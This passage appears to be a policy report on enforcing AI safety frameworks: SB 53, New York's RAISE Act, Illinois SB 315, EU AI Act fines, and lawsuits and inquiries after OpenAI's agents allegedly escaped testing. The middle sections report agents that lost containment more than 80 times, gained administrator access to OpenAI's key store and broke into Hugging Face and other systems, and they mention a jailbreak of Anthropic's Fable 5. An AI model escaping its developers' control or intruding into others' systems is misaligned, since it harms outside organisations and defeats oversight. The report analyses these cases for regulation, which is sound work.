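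The Code is voluntary, so a company that breaches a framework written under it does not automatically break the law. Suppose a signatory promises two layers of protection against model theft and installs only one. The Commission would have to decide whether one layer satisfied the Act. The broken promise would be strong evidence against the company, but the company could still argue that one layer was adequate. In California, the same argument would affect only the size of the fine.

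If the company first deleted the second layer from its framework and then did not install it, California would probably have no case. The Commission would still have much the same case as before, because the duty to reduce the risk comes from the Act, which the company cannot amend.

The Commission also has much stronger powers than an American attorney general has under the state laws. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

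Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that refuses can be fined. Article 93 does not mention an order to stop training. The Commission could probably put pressure on development by demanding safeguards, but its clearest power is over which models Europeans can use.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU AI Act and Code |
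|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for frameworks | August 2026 for enforcement |
| Who needs a framework | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Providers of systemic-risk models that sign the Code's safety chapter |
| Duty | Publish a framework and comply with it | Same, but "in detail" | Same, plus a yearly audit | Reduce systemic risk; signatories do so through a framework |
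| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Power to withdraw a model | None in this law | None for breaking a framework | None for breaking a framework | Yes |
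| Power to stop development | None in this law | None for breaking a framework | None for breaking a framework | None stated |

### How large the fines are

OpenAI's finance chief said its annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, Sherwood News reported in January 2026. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.005% of that. The European maximum of 3% of turnover would be $600 million, or 600 times as large. The alternative European limit of €15 million applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

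| Penalty | Amount | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.005% |
| SB 53, ten violations | $10 million | 0.05% |
| RAISE Act or SB 315, ten violations | $1 million + 9 × $3 million = $28 million | 0.14% |
| EU AI Act, maximum | $600 million | 3% |

These figures are rough because annualized revenue usually means a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A fast-growing company's actual turnover for the year is lower, and so is the maximum European fine. OpenAI has also kept growing, and in September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that its annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. At that level, 3% would be $2.1 billion, and OpenAI would earn $1 million in about seven and a half minutes.

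The maximum penalty also depends on how a court counts violations. SB 53 does not specify whether leaving a safeguard off for 30 days is one violation or thirty, so the maximum could be $1 million or $30 million. In New York and Illinois, a company would have a good argument for counting it as one. Both states' laws set a daily penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement but not for breaking a framework, which suggests that legislators did not intend a daily penalty for broken frameworks.

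Whether a fine deters a company depends on how it compares with what the company gains by breaking its promise, rather than with the company's revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, two weeks of revenue is about $770 million. If installing a safeguard delayed a model by two weeks and cost the company 1% of its revenue in that time, skipping the safeguard would save it $7.7 million. Skipping it would still be profitable after a single $1 million fine, even if the company were certain to get caught. The maximum European fine, $600 million, would deter the company if it thought the chance of paying it was above about 1.3%, since 1.3% of $600 million is about $7.8 million.

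Besides leading to a fine, a lawsuit could make internal documents public, frighten customers and investors, and help the attorney general win broader orders under other laws. Executives may care about these effects much more than a $1 million fine. In the EU, maximum fines are rarely a good guide to what companies pay, and the Commission has not yet shown how it would calculate one for an AI model. But it could also keep a model off the European market, which could cost a company more than any fine.

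### Enforcement so far

The Commission began by sending companies formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the AI Office's powers took effect. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set of requests, the Commission asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, an issue that has little to do with catastrophic risk.

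The AI Office called these "simple" requests. Mondaq says companies may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system but can be fined for a misleading reply. The Next Web reports that providers of general-purpose models can be fined for refusing a request. It isn't clear which rule would apply to a "simple" request sent to such a provider, but the companies that received the safety questions answered them.

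In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, convened the AI Office's panel of scientific experts to discuss the incidents in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* called the Commission's next step an investigation, but described another request for information. It added that the Commission's claim of authority over models that escape from testing could lead to its first legal clashes with the companies.

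On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had taken place in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She said that requests for information were always the first step and that investigations were also possible. By late November, the main enforcement news in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was still the questions to the two companies, along with a call from civil society groups for full enforcement.

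Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft rules that would normally give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart the five years, up to a limit of ten. If the draft becomes law, a company that broke the rules in 2026 could still face a fine in the 2030s. The long period would help officials build a careful case, but it would do little to stop a dangerous model quickly.

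California's attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating the SB 53 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, and the state's later suit against OpenAI relies on general law. Neither is an example of the state fining a company for breaking its own framework. The suit suggests that the state may prefer general law when an incident has a victim, because general law offers it more than a $1 million fine and does not depend on how the company worded its promises.

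### Adding auditors

An attorney general cannot sue over a breach that nobody outside the company knows about. SB 53 requires companies to describe their use of outside testers, but it does not require them to have an auditor check whether they follow their frameworks. The Assembly committee had proposed requiring yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the new profession of AI auditing time to grow, but the final law left them out.

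From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, a duty that has no equivalent in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law, which includes following its own framework, and explain any material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

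An audit would probably have caught something like the missing month of monitoring, if the company kept records of it. But the company chooses the auditor and can restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying. It can also redact the report before the attorney general sees it, for example to protect trade secrets or security. An auditor who wants to be hired again may prefer to call a breach immaterial. Illinois can fine a company that skips its audit, but only up to the same limits as for breaking its framework, so a company with a serious breach to hide might choose to skip the audit and pay the fine.

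California added two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. An auditing law helps enforce frameworks only if developers have to use auditors, the auditors can see what happens inside the company, and their findings reach someone who can sue. Illinois' law meets the first two conditions fairly well and the third only partly, because of the redactions.

### OpenAI's call for a stricter SB 53

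In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models in training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity rules throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier.

The change would be important because it would turn monitoring from a promise into a legal standard, which a company could not escape by editing its framework. The standard would also apply to rivals that had never promised to monitor their training, which would reduce the disadvantage a careful company faces when others skip the expense.

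Critics see a more self-interested motive. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specializes in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra staff, technology and committees would slow smaller developers and could create a regulatory "moat" around established ones. OpenAI made a similar point in 2025, warning Governor Newsom that large firms could absorb the costs of regulation but young companies often could not. By August 2026, it was describing its own new safeguards as a source of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

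The strength of the objection depends on who would have to comply. If the monitoring rule applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, most start-ups would be exempt, and the rule would mainly disadvantage companies that had just crossed that line. If it applied to everyone who trains a model above 10²⁶ operations, a small developer could face much the same engineering costs as OpenAI with far less money to pay for them. But a small developer's model could also escape and attack someone, so exempting small developers would carry a risk too. Kimura himself accepted that the rules might both protect OpenAI's position and be necessary for safety.

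### Federal law and the states

A federal law could strengthen this system or remove most of it. The US Constitution lets Congress override, or pre-empt, state laws, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress pre-empted all three state laws without replacing them, breaking a framework would stop being an offence under them, though other laws might still apply.

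Opponents of state AI regulation have tried to block it at the federal level. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

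The order did not stop Illinois from passing SB 315 the following summer. Governor JB Pritzker said when he signed it in July 2026 that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling", according to the Daily Herald. He blamed special interests that profit from a lack of regulation. New York and Illinois copied much of California's text, so the usual argument for pre-emption, that companies should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules, is weaker for these three laws than for state AI laws in general.

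The states have also planned for federal rules that could replace their own. California and New York can let developers satisfy their incident reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois would go further and accept compliance with federal rules in place of its whole law, but only if those rules also required independent audits at least roughly as strict as its own. If Congress overrode the state laws without requiring audits, Illinois could not require them either.

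## What officials did after the incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best available test of the claim. It harmed an outside company, OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, and critics accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework. SB 53 had been in force for six months. Officials responded, some within two weeks. The laws they relied on help to show whether the suspected breach was a major reason for their response.

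| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Legal ground | What they sought | Position at the start of December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general | Consumer-protection and data-privacy law | Preservation of records; an end to certain hacking tests | A request, with no court order behind it |
| 24 August | Alabama's attorney general | State investigation | Answers to a subpoena | No suit over the attack reported |
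| September | California's attorney general | State investigation | Answers to a subpoena | Led to the November suit |
| 28 September | Florida's attorney general | Deceptive practices, negligence, public nuisance and other claims | A temporary ban on new models without outside approval | No ruling reported |
| 30 September (date confirmed) | Federal Trade Commission | Probably the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Information from several AI companies | No outcome reported |
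| 14 October | Eight states | Mainly consumer protection | Civil penalties | No ruling reported |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | Unfair competition and public nuisance | An injunction, penalties and profits | No ruling reported |

### The letter from fifteen states

On 3 August, thirteen days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, fifteen Republican attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They said OpenAI might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, but named no specific statute.

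The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, including records of earlier intrusions, complaints about missing safeguards, and any policy or protocol for keeping evaluations safe. The last category would cover the Preparedness Framework, although they did not name it. A company that destroys documents after receiving such a letter risks penalties if the dispute reaches court, so the request had some force even without a judge's order. The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful activities.

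They then asked OpenAI to "immediately cease and desist" from internal evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced, complex attacks, and not to resume the tests until it had shown that it could run them in a controlled and responsible way. The letter was only a request, so OpenAI could lawfully refuse.

The request would also have made OpenAI's framework harder to apply. OpenAI needs demanding hacking tests to find out whether a model has reached the High or Critical level. If it stopped the tests but kept training, it might build a Critical model without knowing. Officials could have avoided this by asking OpenAI to stop both the tests and the training, or to keep testing under outside supervision.

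OpenAI does not seem to have stopped such tests. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September based on the model's success at breaking into well-defended software, though some of that testing may have happened before the letter arrived.

### Subpoenas and the federal inquiry

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, had signed the letter, and three weeks later he issued a subpoena. His office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) accuses OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" in connection with the attack. A company can challenge a subpoena in court, but it can't ignore one as it might a letter.

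California attorney general Rob Bonta had already helped clear OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. One commitment was to have an internal committee review each model's safety and security.

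That agreement might be easier for California to enforce than the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI would normally need the state's consent to change the agreement. If OpenAI had skipped a review the agreement required, Bonta could have accused it of breaking a promise to the state. He has not sued on that ground.

Bonta said in September that his office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. By then Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems during tests. California has so far sued only OpenAI.

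The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, is conducting an industry-wide inquiry. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, describes it as following the Hugging Face attack. But Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the inquiry was already under way when OpenAI disclosed the attack. If Axios is right, the disclosure cannot have caused the inquiry, though it may have made it more urgent. Myrow notes that such investigations can take years.

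The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but it usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It more often settles with an order that binds the company for years, then seeks penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted an order about its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. An FTC order could similarly expose an AI company to penalties for breaking its safety promises, but probably too late to affect the models that prompted the inquiry.

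Federal law also makes hacking a crime, but the main statute punishes people who intentionally get into computers without permission. Nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI intended its agents to attack Hugging Face. Prosecutors would have an easier case against a person who ordered such an attack.

### Florida's motion and the eight states' suits

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, seven weeks before the company disclosed the attack. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state brought ten counts against five OpenAI companies and Altman personally. It asked for damages, an injunction and up to $10,000 per violation.

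Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI relies mainly on the state's ban on deceptive and unfair trade practices. A practice is deceptive, roughly, if it is likely to mislead ordinary people about something that would affect their decisions. The state can get the full penalty if OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, as Open Class Actions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* explains. The attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that OpenAI told people ChatGPT was safe while ignoring repeated warnings from experts. He also alleges that the chatbot encourages violence and self-harm and collects children's data without meaningful parental oversight, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*.

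Uthmeier also signed the August letter, and on 28 September he asked for much more. He moved for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without a third party's approval. If a judge granted it, Florida would have achieved a halt to development, the most severe intervention in the ranking, without having to prove that OpenAI breached its framework.

The motion faces several difficulties. A judge normally grants a temporary injunction only if the state is likely to win its case, the state would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and the injunction would serve the public interest. The order should also relate to the wrong the state is suing over. Florida's June complaint is about how OpenAI designed and marketed ChatGPT, so OpenAI can argue that stopping all new models goes far beyond the alleged wrong. Uthmeier could answer that the July attack showed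 a danger, and that a ruling years later would come too late to prevent it. He would still have to connect that danger to a claim in the case.

The suits that eight states filed against OpenAI on 14 October have less to do with safety frameworks, because a state can win such a case without showing that OpenAI broke any promise about catastrophic risk. The Associated Press reports that the states say ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model.

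The Canadian province of British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, accusing it of failing to report violent activity on ChatGPT by the person who carried out a mass school shooting, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Governments are evidently willing to sue AI companies, but most of those that have sued did so over harm to users.

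### Whether a framework can be deceptive

An attorney general whose state has no law like SB 53 could still argue that a company deceived the public by publishing a framework and not following it. American regulators have made this argument about privacy policies since the late 1990s. If a website promises not to sell its users' data and then sells it, the promise was misleading, even though most users never read it.

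California also uses its consumer laws against companies that exaggerate their security. In May 2026 it sued the genetic testing company formerly known as 23andMe over the theft of nearly 7 million people's data. The state alleges that the company advertised its commitment to security while ignoring warnings that someone had broken in (Bloomberg Government, *California Sues 23andMe Over 2023 Breach of Millions’ Data*, 2026).

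Those cases concern what a company does with its customers' data, whereas safety frameworks mostly concern danger to the public. OpenAI might argue that its statements about internal testing had nothing to do with selling a product. Nike made a similar argument about its public statements on conditions in the factories that made its shoes, but in 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled that such statements could count as commercial speech, which the state can punish if it is misleading. The parties settled before any court decided whether Nike's statements were false. The ruling should help Bonta, because OpenAI's business customers have even more reason to care whether its agents stay under control than shoe buyers have to care about factory conditions.

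Much would then depend on how the company had worded its framework. Suppose a framework contains these three sentences:

- "We monitor every hacking test." This is a statement of fact, and it is false if the company leaves even one test unmonitored.
- "We use robust safeguards." This is vague enough that the company could defend almost any safeguard as robust.
- "We will stop development if a model becomes too dangerous." This is a promise about the future. If the company later breaks it, the state would probably still have to show that the company never meant to keep it, or left it on its website after deciding not to.

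The third sentence matters most for preventing a catastrophe, but it is harder to use in a deception case than the first. A company that honestly intended to stop and then changed its mind would breach the framework, but would not necessarily have deceived anyone.

A model's safety report, such as the one on GPT-5.3-Codex, may therefore be a better basis for a lawsuit than the framework, because it describes what the company is doing at the time. If the report contradicts itself, a court would have to consider what an ordinary reader would have understood from the whole document.

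As under SB 53, companies can reduce their legal risk by making fewer definite statements.

### What California alleges

Attorney General Bonta filed California's suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the part of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53.

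The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California accuses OpenAI of fraud over what it told the public about testing its models. Bonta argues that the company promised secure test environments, strong monitoring and constant oversight, but deliberately removed safeguards during its experiments. He says it also ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. The state can win the fraud claim without proving that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, whereas SB 53 is more lenient because it has a good-faith exception.

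California also alleges that OpenAI let its agents get into other organizations' systems without permission, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the RubyGems software repository, DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation as examples besides Hugging Face. Agents also gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems, and some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

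One allegation comes close to treating a breach of a company's safety framework as a reason for government action. Bonta writes that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing even when it had evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. He uses this as evidence that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading, whereas under SB 53 breaking a published framework would be an offence in itself.

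Bonta does not say in that passage which policies he means. He could mean policies that include the Preparedness Framework, or only OpenAI's internal rules for running experiments. Reports on the suit from the Associated Press, AFP and IBTimes UK do not mention the framework or SB 53. California could still bring SB 53 into the case through the word "unlawful", because a court can treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice. But the allegations about unauthorized access fit laws against hacking more naturally.

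The 23andMe suit suggests that leaving SB 53 out of the caption was deliberate. In that case, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Sues 23andMe Over 2023 Breach of Millions’ DNA Data*, California relied on two specialised privacy statutes as well as the Unfair Competition Law, so Bonta was willing to use a specialised law when he thought it fitted.

Bonta may have had several reasons not to rely on SB 53. OpenAI could dispute whether its framework required a particular safeguard during the July test, and Bonta says the company has withheld much of the evidence he needs. A victory under the law would also have brought only a fine. He may ask to add an SB 53 claim if he finds a clear breach in the company's documents.

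The public nuisance claim doesn't depend on OpenAI's promises. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as clean air, safe roads or, on California's theory, the safe use of computers. The court has to weigh the harm against the social value of the activity. California argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing.

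Courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance extends beyond its traditional uses. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a public nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply the doctrine to opioid marketing, partly because it feared that almost any harmful product could become a public nuisance. The California decision helps Bonta, but the paint had already harmed many children, whereas much of his case concerns attacks that haven't happened, on targets such as power grids, hospitals and banks.

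OpenAI's own safety work may count against it on this claim. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A framework that describes a model's hacking ability as dangerous is further evidence that the company knew of the risk. Following the framework would help OpenAI show that it took care, but a judge could still find the framework inadequate.

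California's earlier handling of GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that the harm mattered more than the suspected breach. Nobody was hurt in that case, and nine months after the Midas Project's complaint California had announced no enforcement action. After the attack on Hugging Face, it sued within four months of the disclosure. Two cases are weak evidence, especially since OpenAI had a plausible defence in the first. But it seems very unlikely that Bonta would have sued if the agents had stayed inside the test environment, even if OpenAI had left out the same safeguards.

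### The fine and the injunction

California has asked for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents once each, the penalty would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

OpenAI would earn this amount in about three minutes, based on the revenue of $70 billion a year that Axios reported in September. The amount is also less than half the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. It may still be too high, because it assumes that every incident was a violation. The incidents are cases that OpenAI itself reported as losses of control, and some may have harmed no one outside the company.

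The total depends mostly on what the court counts. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 separate hostile actions, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

| What the court counts as one violation | Number | Penalty for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| A reported loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| An agent that joined the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| A hostile action in that attack | 17,000 | $85 million |
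| A Californian who saw a misleading statement (invented number) | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

The last two rows are arguable possibilities, not forecasts. But courts sometimes count violations in ways that make small penalties add up to very large totals. In a case about pelvic implants, a California court charged Johnson & Johnson $1,250 for each piece of misleading marketing. An appeals court upheld about $302 million of the penalty in 2022. A judge deciding OpenAI's case could also set the amount below $2,500 per violation, and would consider how serious the conduct was and how much the company could afford.

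If fines were based on the number of people who saw a misleading statement, the largest fine would come from what OpenAI told the public, and the attack would mainly serve as evidence that the statements were false. A company that had promised less might have caused the same damage and been fined far less.

California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct. The amount would be difficult to calculate because an internal test earns nothing directly. The state would have to show how much OpenAI gained by releasing models sooner or spending less on monitoring.

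An injunction could change OpenAI's conduct more than a fine would. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order the company to improve its monitoring of agents and add other safeguards. For example, a court could require staff to watch every hacking test, or forbid tests on computers with any route to the internet. If OpenAI intentionally violated such an order, it would face a penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. The court could also punish it for contempt.

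Ho also said the lawsuit could produce a fuller account of what happened. Before a trial, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. This could show whether OpenAI's staff thought the framework applied to the July test, which outsiders have had to guess from the company's public statements. Much of that evidence would stay hidden if the two sides settled early.

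On 12 November, four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI to seek court-ordered limits without waiting for officials. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, private groups must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct, which an attorney general doesn't have to do. But a private suit can go ahead when no official wants to act. An injunction in such a case would still be government intervention, because a judge would be using the state's power.

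### OpenAI's reply

In its defence, OpenAI cites the technical and independent reports published since July, its stronger safeguards, and its scheme for reporting misaligned behaviour. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took misalignment seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards.

OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out has some basis, since Anthropic's models also entered outside systems. But other labs' conduct wouldn't normally excuse OpenAI under either of California's claims. It could still matter to the nuisance claim, where a judge has to decide what counts as reasonable testing. If every leading lab ran similar tests with similar protection, OpenAI could argue that it met the industry's standard, and California could reply that the standard was too low.

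Bonta and OpenAI also disagree about whether the company obstructed the investigation. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times, Myrow reports. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can brief investigators repeatedly and still withhold important documents. The dispute shows that even a subpoena may achieve little until a judge enforces it.

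OpenAI added that it had found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. California disputes this, citing an intrusion into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. Australia's parliament has held a hearing on the subject. A hearing can make a company explain itself in public, but it can't fine the company or order it to change its tests, and Australian legislators have little power to make executives in San Francisco appear. But Australia's government had the most direct grievance of any government involved, because the agents had taken non-public data from its websites.

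### How far a state court's order could reach

California is better placed than other states to enforce a court order against OpenAI because the company has its headquarters there. OpenAI can't plausibly deny that a California court has authority over it, and the managers who would have to carry out an order work in the state. If OpenAI moved its tests to computers in Texas, an order addressed to the company could still cover those tests.

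Florida's court would have a harder time stopping OpenAI from building new models. The state has good grounds to regulate sales of ChatGPT to people in Florida, but a ban on building any new model would affect work done in California and customers in every other state. OpenAI could argue that the Constitution doesn't allow one state to control business across the country. A judge who sympathised with Uthmeier might therefore limit an order to products sold in Florida, which would leave development almost untouched.

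Neither state's order would bind Anthropic, Google or other developers that were not part of the case. Rivals might improve their testing to avoid a similar suit, as Myrow suggests, or they might use the time to overtake OpenAI. Congress could also pass a law that overrode the states' claims. It is considering a comprehensive AI bill but has not passed it, even with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

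The courts will probably be slow. As of mid-November, no judge had ruled on whether OpenAI broke California law. Bonta discussed the suit in his newsletter on 22 November, but Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported no new step. A trial could be years away, and by then OpenAI may have replaced the models involved several times. It could also appeal against an order and ask for it to be suspended in the meantime. Florida's request for a temporary injunction could produce a much earlier decision, which is one reason to watch it despite its weaknesses.

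A settlement could come sooner than a judgment and would probably be more detailed. California and OpenAI could agree on how the company must isolate its agents, who must monitor them and when it must report an escape. They could copy some of these terms from the Preparedness Framework. If a judge approved the settlement as a court order, OpenAI could no longer change those terms on its own, and breaking them would give California a direct reason to go back to court.

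## Whether governments would choose to use their powers

State lawsuits against OpenAI may take years, but the US government has shown that it can get a model taken offline within hours. It has not yet done so because a company broke its safety framework, so any prediction about how it would respond to a breach has to start from other cases. The closest is its treatment of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026.

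### Why Fable 5 went offline

The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June, which arrived a few days after the model's launch, barred only foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for everyone. The government therefore caused the suspension, although it had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans.

The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. By Anthropic's account, someone had asked Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor ones that were already known. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It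 argued that applying this standard to the whole industry would essentially stop new releases.

The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about the models with the White House before the letter went out. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, would not confirm or deny this to lawmakers, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global. He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation did such assessments. Outsiders can't tell how dangerous the jailbreak was without seeing that evaluation.

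A breach of Anthropic's framework doesn't seem to have prompted the directive. The July 2026 version of the framework has no threshold for hacking ability, and Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and others. Officials don't appear to have used thresholds of their own either. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim as observing that the directive wasn't based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold.

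The legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter could cover Anthropic's own foreign staff.

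*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog was more sceptical. Someone who uses Fable 5 receives its answers but not the model, so it is uncertain whether Anthropic had "released" the model to anyone. Commerce could have argued that some of the answers were controlled technology, but its letter named only the models.

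The dispute ended in a bargain that left the legal question open. The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, then withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June. Anthropic accepted conditions set by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future models before release. The company also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

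Bove also cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. OpenAI agreed later that month when the government asked it to hold back GPT-5.6. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that officials prefer to ask first, and to use formal powers if a company refuses. If so, a company that had broken its framework could often avoid an order by cooperating.

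### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Earlier in 2026, another part of the same government, the Pentagon, had punished Anthropic for keeping limits on its models. It designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, Bove reports. The label normally keeps out suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage. It was still in force in mid-June, according to Forecast International, which described "bad blood" between people on both sides.

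The limits in that dispute were about what a customer may do with a model, whereas safety frameworks are mostly about whether a model is safe enough to build or release. The Pentagon could therefore want more freedom to use Anthropic's models and still want the company to protect them from theft.

But the dispute shows that the government can want a company to breach its safety framework. Suppose a company has promised not to deploy a model without a certain safeguard, and the military wants the model before the safeguard is ready. If the company supplies the model anyway, it breaches its framework, but the officials who asked for the model are unlikely to punish it. If the company refuses, it could lose contracts or be given a damaging label.

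The hostility between officials and Anthropic also makes the Fable 5 case harder to interpret, because officials may have acted more readily than they would have against a company they liked. Their request to OpenAI two weeks later is evidence against this, since it shows they were also worried about a friendlier company's model, though they handled OpenAI more gently.

### What federal powers could reach

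Congress has not created a power for use against AI companies that breach their safety frameworks, so federal officials would have to adapt a power it created for another purpose.

| Power | What the government must establish | Would a breach be enough? |
|---|---|---|
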